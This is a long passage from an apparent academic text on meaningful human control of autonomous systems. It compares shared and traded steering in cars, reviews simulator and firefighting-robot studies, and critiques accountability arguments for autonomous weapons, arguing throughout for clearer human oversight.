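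Bode and Huelss expect autonomous weapons to distribute agency so drastically that human reasoning will probably have no access to decisive parts of it. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* adds that this shared agency arises when people and machines interact, so studying each separately is not enough to understand it. A map that listed only people would leave out the machines' influence, so the analyst should also record which software selected or labelled the information behind each decision, and who chose that software.

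Dividing up the work can leave nobody with the task of connecting the parts, though it does not by itself dilute responsibility. In the bus example, somebody should have checked the compound again shortly before the strike, and the forecast had already made it clear that the pilot would not be able to. If the commander knew this, or was in a position to know it, and went ahead without another check, the commander is responsible. If the procedure divided the facts so that nobody could put them together, there is a responsibility gap, however many people signed the papers. Trabucco likewise warns against assuming that the control people have at each stage adds up to meaningful human control.

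### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want armed forces to replace the idea of meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". S. K. Devitt used the phrase in 2023 for a proposal in which people specify in advance what a weapon may do, much as patients leave instructions for their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a military philosophy with roots in the Prussian army. Under mission command, a commander explains a mission's purpose, limits and desired result, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result.

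In the Australian doctrine they cite, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over how subordinates carry out orders. They think this kind of control conflicts with autonomy. It can require a constant radio link, which an enemy can disrupt, and it slows down machines that armed forces wanted for their speed.

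A fictional rescue illustrates the proposal. A soldier needs urgent surgery, but aircraft cannot approach because of enemy missiles, so the commander sends the soldier in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one partly hidden by trees. The commander instructs the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time.

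The vehicle first slows down because it is raising dust. Slowing down adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to consult the commander, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of this when the vehicle is already partway along the detour, and approves it. The soldier reaches the hospital.

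Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the sort of initiative a commander would expect from a good human subordinate. The vehicle seems to track the commander's reasons, which were to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. But the commander could not have stopped the detour when it began, and approving it later did not change that. In effect, the decision belonged to whoever designed the vehicle to act more freely when it lost contact. If the commander did not know about this feature, the map would show that one person set a limit and someone else created a way around it.

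A better order would have covered the loss of contact. For example, the commander could have allowed a detour of up to 10 per cent without a reply and told the vehicle to wait if it needed more. The vehicle could then still have found its own way, but within limits set by the commander. This matters more for weapons than for ambulances, because if a weapon relaxed its limits whenever it lost contact, an enemy could loosen them by jamming its radio.

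Accountability is the weakest part of the proposal. Hepworth and colleagues want existing military rules to ensure accountability at the level of the whole unit, although they also insist that humans retain it. A human subordinate who abuses their discretion can face a court martial. A machine cannot, so somebody else has to answer for how it uses its discretion, and holding the unit accountable does not identify that person.

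The change of name also matters less than it seems. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account never required this and can accommodate a machine that acts alone within limits a commander understands. The proposal is still useful for mapping decisions, because it requires people to state what a machine may decide by itself and what it should do when nobody answers.

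### A template for the map

A basic map needs five columns, for the decision, the person, their information, the time available and their power to stop or change what happens. The person should be an individual or a specific post, since "the manufacturer" cannot explain what it knew. The information column should contain what the person had at the time, not what investigators discovered later. Here is a map for the overtaking case, with invented details:

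| Decision | Person | Information | Time | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit overtaking under automation | Product manager | Test results, including missed motorcycles | Months | Can forbid it through a software update |
| Approve the car | Official at the approval authority | The manufacturer's summary, which leaves out the missed motorcycles | Weeks | Can refuse approval |
| Prepare drivers with a written warning | Head of driver training | Knows that the car can fail silently, but not how many drivers read the warning | Weeks | Can recommend practice but cannot delay sales |
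| Let the car continue overtaking | Driver | A view of the road, but no warning from the car | Seconds | Can take over with 3 newton metres of torque |
| Change the car after a near miss | Nobody | No reports | No deadline | None |

The map names a person for every decision before the near miss, but the arrangement itself may still have weaknesses. The analyst should look for these before scoring how well each person understood the car and their own responsibility.

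The head of driver training has too little authority for the role. This person knows about the silent failures and may believe that drivers need practice, but can only recommend it. After an accident, the manufacturer could point out that a qualified person was in charge of training. To detect this problem, the analyst can ask whether the sale would have gone ahead even if the head of training had objected. If so, the decision belongs to whoever could have delayed the sale, and the map should name that person.

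The official has the opposite problem, because they can refuse approval but do not know about the missed motorcycles. One way to test any approval is to ask which fact would have led the person to refuse, and whether they would have learned it in time. In the air strike, the presence of civilians would be a reason not to release the bombs, but the pilot could not see them. Even well-informed staff can stop thinking about what they approve. American air force doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that people absorbed in daily routine may lose sight of their objectives and slip into "blind target servicing".

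The last row has no person in it. Drivers who narrowly avoid a motorcyclist may never report it, and the product manager may take the lack of reports as evidence that the car is safe. The manufacturer could have the car record every sharp correction by a driver, but this would help only if someone were required to read the records and could withdraw the permission to overtake.

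## Building control into the machine and testing it in use

In the map of decisions for the overtaking car, the driver has a few seconds to act and can take over by applying 3 newton metres of torque to the steering wheel. Whether that is enough depends partly on how engineers have divided the steering between driver and machine, which the specification sets out. It also depends on what drivers do when the machine makes a mistake, and engineers have to watch people use it to find that out.

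### Ways to divide the work

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) takes its basic distinction from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). In shared control, a person and a machine work on the same task at the same time, while in traded control they work on it at different times and authority passes between them.

In cars, shared control usually means a motor applies gentle forces to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering and follow or resist it. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, is traded control, because it manages the speed until the driver takes over. A warning light is neither, since the driver still does all the steering.

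In traded control, the person supervises while the machine is in charge. Some supervisors never take manual control and can only change a robot's destination or stop it.

| Arrangement | Who acts | Demand on attention | Demand on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | Both at once | Constant, with hands on the controls | Short, because the person is already steering |
| Traded control | Person or machine | Knowing who is in charge and noticing when to take over | Enough to return to the task; researchers usually discuss 10 to 30 seconds for a driver who was doing something else |
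| Supervision | Machine, while the person watches | Long periods of watching with little to do | Enough to understand the problem, choose a response and give a command |

The invented car uses traded control, and its driver supervises during the overtaking.

In De Winter and colleagues' paper, which is written as a debate, Abbink argues that drivers who must catch the automation's mistakes should share the steering. He cites a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. The drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering left the road. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites another experiment, in which the hit rate with 1.4 seconds to contact was 15.2 per cent under shared control and 21.2 per cent when people steered alone. That comparison doesn't include people who handed over the steering (traded control), so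 it supports only part of Abbink's case.

De Winter replies that people kept in the loop still make errors. In one simulator study, people drove faster with shared steering (an average of 113.3 km/h) than without it (105.7 km/h), which offset some of the safety benefit. The driver and car may also push the wheel in opposite directions when only one of them is steering to change lanes, and annoyed drivers may switch the system off.

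His most striking argument is a calculation about emergency steering, based on another simulator experiment. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and towards a collision in the other 1 per cent. In 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions if the automation takes over completely, 55 if it shares control with the driver by applying strong forces to the wheel, and 228 if those forces are weak. The experiment also included emergencies in which the automation does nothing, which are closer to the case of a car that has not detected a motorcyclist, but the calculation leaves them out.

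Petermeijer concludes that traded control works best where the automation is reliable and can give plenty of notice, as on some motorways. Shared control is better in moderately complex traffic, where the automation's limits are hard to define and drivers may have to correct it at any moment. The three researchers present this as a hypothesis, and most of their evidence comes from simulators. The hypothesis seems right for overtaking on a two-way road with a car that fails without warning, provided the driver can easily overpower the motor.

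### The time budget of the overtaking car

Engineers can check whether a driver has enough time by comparing how long the danger takes to develop with how long the correction takes.

When the car starts to drift, it is 3 metres to the side of the motorcyclist. The gap must not fall below 1.5 metres, so the driver has 1.5 metres of room to lose. The gap closes at 0.5 metres per second:

time available = 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3.0 seconds

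The driver needs 1.3 seconds to notice the drift, 0.4 seconds to decide what to do and 0.6 seconds to steer until the gap stops shrinking, which makes 2.3 seconds:

time to spare = 3.0 − 2.3 = 0.7 seconds

The requirement is at least 0.5 seconds, so the car passes.

Now suppose that the motor keeps resisting for a moment after the driver reaches 3 newton metres. This adds 0.6 seconds to the steering, so the correction takes 2.9 seconds. Only 0.1 seconds remain, and the car fails. The handover torque is the same in both versions, so an engineer who checked only that figure would find no difference between them.

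Measuring only the gap would not reveal the problem either. The gap narrows to 1.85 metres in the version that passes and 1.55 metres in the one that fails, and both are above the minimum. The motorcyclist is unharmed each time, but the driver in the failing version would have had almost no margin for a wet road or a slow reaction.

Even the better version passes narrowly. A driver who notices the drift 0.3 seconds later has only 0.4 seconds to spare and fails. A driver with normal reactions also fails if the gap closes at 0.6 metres per second, because the time available falls to 2.5 seconds. A single calculation is therefore only a starting point, and the 2.3-second figure should come from a test with many drivers, including slow ones.

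### A simulator study of silent failures

George and colleagues tested shared and traded steering in almost the same situation. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. They could steer but not brake the simulated car, which travelled along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake traffic moving at 40 km/h.

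After practising, each participant drove one trial by hand and eight with automation, four in each mode and in random order. In the shared mode, the driver and the automation both applied torque throughout. In the traded mode, the automation lost its authority when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres, a fifteenth of the invented car's threshold. It began to regain authority once the driver's torque had stayed below 0.2 newton metres for more than a second.

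In every automated trial, the car steered towards one motorcycle without warning and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position in the traffic. They had told participants that the system was still in development, might cause collisions and needed correcting when it behaved unsafely.

After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. These covered whether the driver had sufficient control, whether the car understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver understood the car, whether the two were working together, and whether the driver felt responsible. The other two covered safety and trust.

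The simulator also recorded what drivers did. The table shows the difference between traded and shared control in standard deviations, after allowing for variation between individual drivers. A positive number means a higher value under traded control.

| Measure | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | +1.33 | below 0.001 |
| Largest torque the driver applied | +0.57 | below 0.001 |
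| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Conflict between the driver's and the automation's torques | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Deviation from the automation's planned path | −0.10 | 0.48 |

With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, intervened more often, used less force and kept a longer time to collision. The other four measures showed no clear difference.

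The two largest effects need some caution because part of each may come from how the researchers defined the measures. They counted a reaction as beginning when the driver's torque conflicted with the automation's in the shared mode, but when the driver gained authority in the traded mode. They also counted takeovers differently in the two modes. The largest torque and the time to collision are safer evidence because they are defined the same way in both modes, but their effects are smaller.

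The questionnaire was harder to connect with behaviour. George and colleagues predicted 15 relationships between ratings and recorded measures and confirmed one. The more the driver's and the automation's torques conflicted, the less drivers felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). But the automation followed a prerecorded path without adapting to the driver. The rating reflected how well the steering matched drivers' expectations, so a high score would not show that the car met the tracking condition.

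A second relationship was statistically significant but opposite to the prediction. Drivers who reacted later tended to report *more* control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). One explanation the researchers consider is that late reactions require larger corrections, which may feel more like being in charge. Whatever the cause, a manufacturer could not establish that drivers have enough control just by asking them.

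Participants rated shared control higher than traded control for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The researchers did not correct these exploratory comparisons for multiple testing, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Participants felt fairly responsible in both modes. In written comments, one driver reported feeling less responsible when shared control seemed to force a manoeuvre, and another when traded control left nothing to do at the wheel.

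The sample and test conditions limit how far the results apply to drivers in general. The participants were students and researchers in Delft, many with little experience of automated cars, and 24 people may be too few to detect weaker relationships. They faced no real danger and could not slow down, which is what many drivers would try first. They also met a failure in every automated trial, about once every two minutes, so they had better reason to stay alert than drivers whose cars seldom fail. Both modes were simple versions without features such as audible warnings. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation.

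### Team design patterns

When a person cannot hold the controls all the time, designers need other ways to keep the machine under control. A team design pattern is a reusable scheme that describes how people and machines work together and what this requires of them. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five:

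| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs or supervises the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the situation | Small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | Several people do so together | A complete picture between them | Reaper drone with a pilot, sensor operator and others |
| Prior | A person gives precise instructions beforehand | The ability to foresee what the machine will meet | Harpy, a weapon that searches for a specified type of radar |
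| Goal-based | A person sets a goal and the machine chooses its actions | Foresight and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | Fictional drones that hunt people by their faces |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate as the task develops | Justified trust in the team | Soldiers and robots searching a house |

They thought the AI of the time could not achieve the last pattern. They also doubted that anyone could predict the face-hunting drones well enough to control them, so a system can fit the description of a pattern and still not meet its requirements.

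Prior control shows how to apply a pattern. Suppose a soldier wants a drone to photograph a village that contains sacred buildings.

1. The soldier checks whether real-time control is possible. It may not be if the radio link is poor, the drone must stay silent, events move too fast or there are too many drones to direct.
2. The soldier imagines what the drone will meet, including anything morally important. In this case, flying low over the sacred buildings would be wrong.
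3. The soldier turns this judgement into exact instructions, a route that avoids the buildings. The drone then has no moral decisions to make.
4. The drone flies the route without contacting the soldier. If the village is as the soldier imagined, van Diggelen and colleagues count the flight as meaningfully controlled. If a funeral procession crosses the route, the soldier failed to foresee it and may have lost control.

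The final step makes control depend too much on luck. Tracking concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, so a drone that would have flown over a funeral does not become responsive to the soldier's reasons just because no funeral took place that week. To have control, the soldier should need a prediction that is well grounded as well as correct.

One way to give users better grounds for their predictions is to reduce how much they have to predict. The Harpy can search for at most two hours, so its user does not have to foresee the whole day, and its makers did not design it for unpredictable places such as cities. Another way is to add an instruction, such as keeping away from crowds. But the drone would then have to recognise crowds, and the soldier would have to know how reliably it does so. Adding such an instruction moves the design towards goal-based control and its additional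 requirement.

Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose a pattern further down the table only if they have a compelling reason. The simpler patterns suit unpredictable and risky tasks. The overtaking car needs somebody to watch the road as it drives. Prior control would not work, because no driver can say before a journey which motorcyclist the car will miss.

### Sharing out moral decisions in a fire

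Watching a robot constantly can take as much effort as operating it. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) describe a pattern meant to reduce this burden. The robot estimates how morally sensitive each decision is, passes the sensitive ones to a person and makes the others itself. The person can change this allocation at any time. A known disadvantage is that operators with too much or too little to do may miss a moral decision that the robot has wrongly kept for itself.

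These misses can be counted. The hit rate is the share of wrongly kept decisions that the operator takes back:

hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

In a focus group, five experts agreed that misses by an overloaded operator indicate a lack of meaningful human control. They were less worried about unnecessary interventions. That seems reasonable for a single decision, but an operator who keeps intervening needlessly may be too busy to catch the next important decision.

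Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, then tested the pattern in a computer simulation. Each of 72 participants supervised two robots, one at a time, as they searched a burning office building for victims. Sensitivity ran from 0 to 6. The researchers built their formulas with advice from Rotterdam's fire brigade and ratings from a survey of 54 people. For the decision to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim, the formula was:

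M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

Here M is the moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. With 40 minutes left, the temperature above the threshold and the victim far from the source, M is 6.47 − 2.00, or 4.47.

One robot passed decisions with a sensitivity above 3.5 to the participant, and the other passed on only those above 5.0. The less autonomous robot would therefore ask the participant about this rescue, while the more autonomous one would decide for itself. People in the survey had started to feel uncomfortable with a machine deciding when the sensitivity reached about 4.2. The researchers used this figure as their standard, so a participant supervising the more autonomous robot should have taken the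 decision back.

Participants intervened in only 26.99 per cent of the cases that called for it on average, but they varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 29.70 percentage points. Only 52.78 per cent noticed any difference between the robots, although one passed 70.62 per cent of decisions to people and the other passed 18.58 per cent.

To score control, the researchers measured participants' sense of operational control, knowledge of the situation, understanding of the robot, interventions and sense of moral responsibility. They converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest as the overall score, on the principle that control is limited by its weakest component. The average was 46.90 per cent with the more autonomous robot and 50.58 per cent with the less autonomous one, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

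The scoring may explain some of this difference. A participant who accepted every allocation made no mistakes with the less autonomous robot, but was counted as missing important decisions with the more autonomous one. The comparison is still fair, since a robot that requires less vigilance is easier to control. But the percentages combine survey answers, test questions and behaviour, so they do not mean that people had "half" of meaningful human control.

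The study also compared three kinds of explanation. One group saw only the robot's sensitivity estimate and its allocation, a second also saw how much each feature had contributed to the estimate, and a third saw the possible consequences of each option instead. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions, especially sensitive ones. The overall effect was weak, though, and explanations made no significant difference to the control score. Having the robot ask about sensitive decisions therefore seems more promising than relying on better explanations to make people intervene.

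The participants came from a university and the researchers' personal contacts, and 68 of the 72 were under 35. Their task was closer to playing a computer game than to commanding a fire crew. Professional firefighters might intervene more readily, or might trust a familiar robot more than they should.

### Faults that appear only in use

A specification does not show whether a driver is paying attention. A driver can have a licence, good training and a light steering wheel and still be looking at a phone. Better automation can make inattention worse. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers braked later with automation that had always worked than with automation that worked half the time, perhaps because they expected the automation to deal with the danger. Improving the invented car's detection might therefore protect most motorcyclists but make drivers slower to react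 to those it still missed.

People may also be paying attention but be wrong about what the machine will do. A mode error is an action that would suit one state of a machine but not the state it is in. The traded steering in the Delft simulator could easily have led to one. A driver who steered around the motorcycle and then relaxed would have returned authority to the automation after about a second, perhaps while still believing they were in charge. Shared control has a similar problem, since drivers may not feel very light forces and may be unsure whether the system is on.

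Researchers can detect such mistakes by pausing a simulation and asking participants what is happening and what the machine will do next. Verhagen and colleagues paused each task twice and asked eight questions each time. Understanding of the robot was most often the weakest part of participants' control scores.

Engineers can measure how strongly a steering wheel resists correction without involving users, but they need users to find out whether that force is too strong, because the answer depends on who is steering, how they hold the wheel and how much time they have. In emergency steering, strong forces can stop a panicking driver from making things worse, but the same forces may be impossible to overcome when the automation is wrong. Tests should therefore cover both necessary and unnecessary interventions by the automation.

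Test conditions matter as much as the measurements. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) sets out a scenario with teams of three soldiers and five robots, and varies whether the robots are in sight and whether the network connection holds. The designers gave the robots no moral rules so that any moral problems would be easy to see.

The most important condition for testing the overtaking car is surprise. Test drivers should complete many uneventful journeys before one in which the car fails to detect a motorcyclist, and they should not know in advance which journey that will be. Some drivers should also meet an oncoming car at the same moment.

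## Checking that the levels fit together

A test with real users can reveal a fault in a plan that seemed sound. In the failing version of the overtaking car example, which uses invented figures, a stiff motor leaves the driver 0.1 seconds to spare instead of the required 0.5. Yet the handover torque matches the specification, the driver received the written warning and an official approved the car. An analyst who examined each level separately could easily miss the problem, so the next step is to check the levels against each other.

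### Constraints in both directions

Purposes and plans limit what engineers may build. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a book chapter on designing complex systems, describes a hierarchy in which each level restricts the components below it. If the overtaking car has to protect riders, the manufacturer must rule out manoeuvres that endanger them, even if those manoeuvres would help to sell the car. The engineers must also choose a motor that drivers can overpower in time.

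The abilities of machines and people also limit which plans and promises are credible. The manufacturer's plan depends on a driver who watches the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, studied drivers as they got used to a Volvo system that keeps the car centred in its lane. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, once they had used the system for a month, the drivers showed signs of disengagement more than twice as often as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. A manufacturer that knows this cannot credibly promise that a written warning will keep its drivers attentive.

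When planners ignore such limits, the operator tends to be blamed. Investigators have attributed most accidents and incidents in highly automated aircraft to human error. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* traces them instead to how designers combined the aircraft, its electronics and the cockpit controls, and to the demands this placed on pilots.

### Umbrello's two-level argument

Umbrello applies the same idea to weapons and draws a bold conclusion from it. His argument has three premises:

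1. Military planning limits what any agent in an operation can do, whether the agent is a soldier or a machine.
2. Designers can make a weapon respond to the reasons of the people who plan and command its use.
3. When planning and design are both in place, investigators can trace the weapon's actions to people who understood it and can answer for it, so there is no responsibility gap.

He concludes that "full" autonomy, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement, is not a problem in itself.

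The premise about planning comes from air strikes such as the one Ekelhof describes, in which planners decide the target, the weapon and how much harm is acceptable before take-off. A machine that replaced the pilot would operate within the same limits. In 2012, an advisory board to the US Department of Defense similarly said that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

The premise about design relies on the tracking condition, under which a weapon should respond both to distal reasons, such as obeying the law of war, and to proximal ones, such as calling off a strike because of new intelligence. Umbrello thinks better automation can make a weapon more responsive to both. He also says an off switch is not enough, because a commander who can stop a weapon may still not understand why it acts as it does.

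The two levels depend on each other because planners must know what a weapon will do to choose the right one for a mission, and designers can build in the planners' aims and limits only if they know them. He therefore wants the experts who plan missions to join the design teams, so that companies do not develop a weapon first and look for a use afterwards.

### When the weapon kills civilians

Umbrello tests the argument on an autonomous weapon that kills civilians inside the area its planners set. If the deaths are within the planners' estimate, and the estimate follows the rules on proportionality, he does not treat them as a sign that the weapon escaped control. Investigators can trace the deaths to the briefing and to the people who accepted the risk.

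He calls it "technical recalcitrance" when the weapon kills far more people than the planners accepted. Investigators then have to find out whether the designers made the weapon as responsive as possible to the intentions of the people in charge. If the designers did not, the weapon was not under meaningful human control, and using it was unlawful.

The journal article that first set out this argument says that such a weapon "was under" meaningful human control. This must be a slip, because the next sentence calls the weapon's deployment unlawful. Umbrello's thesis corrects the wording to "cannot be said to be under" such control.

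Both halves of the case are open to objection. A death toll within the estimate does not show that the weapon tracked anyone's reasons. Suppose planners accept that an attack on an ammunition depot may kill two civilians nearby. The weapon mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry and kills the two people inside. The number is within the estimate, but the planners accepted two deaths only as a side effect of destroying the depot.

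When the toll exceeds the estimate, the problem is the phrase "as responsive as possible". Engineers might do everything that current technology allows and still produce a weapon that cannot tell an ambulance from a lorry in the rain. That weapon would fail the tracking condition, however carefully they designed it. The standard should be whether the weapon is responsive enough for the place where commanders will use it, and if no weapon is, they should not use one there.

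### Being confined is not being responsive

The limits that planning places on a weapon do not by themselves amount to control. Soldiers choose where to lay a landmine, record its position and may fit a timer that disables it after a month. But the mine responds only to weight, so it explodes under a child as readily as under an enemy soldier.

Umbrello can reply that he adds design because he never relies on planning alone. This is fair, but planning then contributes less to the conclusion than his discussion of "full" autonomy suggests. Critics of fully autonomous weapons usually mean weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and seldom weapons without any limits. This is why Article 36 demanded control over individual attacks.

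A better reply is that confinement can reduce how much responsiveness a weapon needs. A gun system such as MANTIS does not have to recognise airliners if the army has closed the airspace. But soldiers who lay a mine on a footpath know very little about who will step on it next year. The value of a limit therefore depends on how well the planners know what is inside it and how long their knowledge stays accurate.

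### Can a weapon respond to its planners' reasons?

Learning systems make the premise about design harder to defend. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People can specify the outcome they want, but they cannot control how the program reaches it and may not understand how it does so. Umbrello concedes much of this, writing that AI systems that learn are likely to acquire features their designers neither intended nor foresaw, and that these features may be opaque to humans.

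One can answer that tracking concerns what a system does, not how it works inside. A commander does not need to understand every calculation if the weapon reliably holds fire when it should. This seems right in principle, but somebody has to establish that the weapon is reliable. Developers can test a Go program on a great many games because Go has fixed rules and a clear result. Testing is harder in war, where the enemy changes tactics and people argue afterwards about whether a target was legitimate.

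As a remedy, Umbrello and van de Poel propose extending value sensitive design to a system's whole life, so that designers keep monitoring it for unintended effects and redesign it when necessary. Their example is a Covid-19 contact-tracing app. An app's designers can often correct a fault before it does much damage, but a fault in a weapon may go unnoticed until it kills a family. A stricter rule would forbid the weapon from learning after its final tests, so that commanders at least deploy the system that the engineers tested.

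Schwarz also doubts that planners' reasons are independent of the machine. She argues that technologies shape what their users notice and consider, and are not neutral tools for purposes users already have. For example, the US Army's ATLAS programme aims to help crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, but does not decide whether an object is hostile. If operators' reasons come from the list, a weapon could respond perfectly to those reasons even though the operators added almost nothing of their own.

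This objection goes too far if it implies that nobody who relies on an instrument is in control, since commanders have long relied on scouts and radar. But it does show that the analyst should check whether the people whose reasons the weapon tracks have any source of information that the same software did not filter, and enough time to use it.

Umbrello counts calling off a strike because of new intelligence among the reasons a weapon should track. This is also in tension with his claim that a fully autonomous weapon could in principle meet the conditions for control even if nobody could intervene, because a weapon that nobody can reach cannot respond to anything its commander learns after launch. Hepworth and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which meaningful human control requires adequate awareness, room to decide and the capacity to intervene.

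Umbrello grants that his account is harder to apply to weapons on the ground. Unlike aircraft, which usually attack from a distance, they get close to people whose situation may change by the minute. He proposes a weapon that responds to a commander who is on the spot or monitoring the mission. This is sensible, but it again involves a person at the time of the attack, which "full" autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary.

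He takes the difference as a reason to regulate air, ground and naval weapons separately instead of banning them all. That distinction is too crude, because a drone circling over a town for hours faces the same difficulty as a ground robot, while a gun guarding a fenced, empty strip of land may not.

### Does anyone answer for the result?

Good planning and design can still leave a gap in responsibility. In the split between programmers and commanders that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, each level can look complete even though nobody meets the whole tracing condition.

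Putting planners on the design team should help, because they would learn what the weapon cannot do. But Umbrello sometimes treats the armed forces and the arms industry together as one collective agent. He expects that identifying the responsible group will lead to the individuals within it, though finding those individuals is often the hardest step. A team can share knowledge even if nobody on it has the authority to withdraw the weapon.

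Verdiesen objects that Umbrello's model lacks a governance layer. She places it in the socio-technical layer of her framework, alongside two other accounts that she thinks focus on how humans and machines interact. This seems unfair to Umbrello, who argues at length that the relationship between operator and weapon is the wrong place to look for meaningful human control. In reply to an earlier version of her criticism, he says that military planning supplies the governance. This is partly true, since planners work under mandates and rules of engagement that come from outside their unit.

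His reply does not make the review independent, because the people who planned an operation also check whether the plan was adequate. He agrees that her framework identifies a real gap in oversight while a weapon is in use, and hopes that value sensitive design will fill it. A design method can produce a better monitoring system, but it can't create an institution with the power to stop an operation.

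The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Umbrello draws. A weapon that nobody supervises during an attack might be under meaningful human control if its planners know what it will encounter, tests show that it responds properly to those circumstances, and a particular person understands all this and is accountable for it. Most places where armies want to use such weapons are probably not that predictable.

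### A procedure for checking the links

Safety engineers have a method for checking whether planning and design fit together. In *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission*, Owens, Herring and colleagues (2008) link each item in a specification to other items. As in Rasmussen's hierarchy, the upward links show why an item is there and the downward links show how it works.

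Their example is a spacecraft that must land on a planet. The accident to prevent is damage to the spacecraft, which could happen if it touched the surface at more than 10 metres per second. A safety constraint therefore forbids landing faster than that. Two design decisions implement the constraint. A sensor measures vertical speeds of up to 15 metres per second, and the spacecraft switches to a contingency mode when it detects a speed above 10. Someone who wanted to replace the sensor could follow the links upwards to the safety constraint and the accident it is meant to prevent.

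A link shows that one item contributes to another, but not that it contributes enough. The landing could still fail if somebody had miscalibrated the sensor. Owens and colleagues therefore also look for four ways control can be inadequate: a necessary action is missing, an action is unsafe, it comes too late, or it stops too soon or goes on too long.

The same method works for the value, organisation, design and interaction levels if "up" means towards purposes and "down" means towards what happens in use. The links may skip a level, as when a value sets a limit on the gap between car and motorcycle. For each requirement, the analyst does the following:

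1. State the requirement precisely enough to test, and name the person responsible for it.
2. Look up, and find the value, law or plan that justifies it. If there is none, either the requirement is unnecessary or it serves a purpose that nobody has admitted.
3. Look down, and list everything that has to work for the requirement to hold, including what people must notice and do. If the list is empty, the requirement is only a wish.
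4. Check whether the items on the list are sufficient together, using measurements where possible.
5. Record the assumptions, and who must repeat the check when one of them changes.

For the failing version of the overtaking car, part of the result might look like this:

| Requirement | What justifies it | What realises it | Is that enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver can correct a drift with 0.5 seconds to spare | Protection of other road users, with an allowance for conditions such as a wet road | A driver who notices in time, and a motor that yields | No, only 0.1 seconds remain |
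| A torque of 3 newton metres hands over the steering | The driver's authority over the car, and protection against accidental takeovers | The steering motor and its software | No, the motor goes on resisting |
| Drivers are ready for silent failures | The driver's legal duty to supervise | A written warning | Unknown, because nobody has checked who reads it |
| The manufacturer learns of near misses | The duty to correct a dangerous design | Nothing | No |

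The second row explains the failure in the first. The motor's resistance is a control action that lasts too long, so the driver's correction comes too late. The threshold is meant to give the driver authority, but the driver does not yet have it while the motor is still resisting.

According to *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, engineers can do most of this check in a text editor with hyperlinks, and they can fill in the levels in any order as long as they complete them all. It also says that expert reviewers, rather than automated tools or formal proofs, will probably find most safety-related errors in a specification. For the car, the reviewers should include a motorcyclist.

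Recording assumptions matters because safe designs can become unsafe when circumstances change. The time budget assumes that a driver notices the drift in 1.3 seconds. If the engineers measured that time with people on their first day in the car, they should measure it again in light of the IIHS finding about the first month. Without a written record, they might not realise that the finding affects their work.

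Verdiesen describes a cycle that keeps such a check up to date. Before deployment, people derive verifiable requirements from values. During deployment they monitor the system's behaviour, and afterwards they review it and revise the requirements for the next use. She simulated part of this cycle for a surveillance drone. Users set limits before a flight and compare the drone's behaviour with them afterwards. Because she assumed that communication during the flight might be impossible, nobody could intervene when the drone broke a rule.

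Her research also shows how easily a link between levels can go missing. The experts she consulted chose values that mattered for autonomous weapons, including safety, proportionality and accountability. But she took the limits in the simulation from existing military rules, such as the boundaries of an area of operations, rather than deriving them from those values. She acknowledges this and believes the derivation is possible. Until somebody attempts it, we can conclude that a drone that stays within its boundaries follows the rules, but not that its behaviour is consistent with the experts' values.

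### Three remedies for the overtaking car

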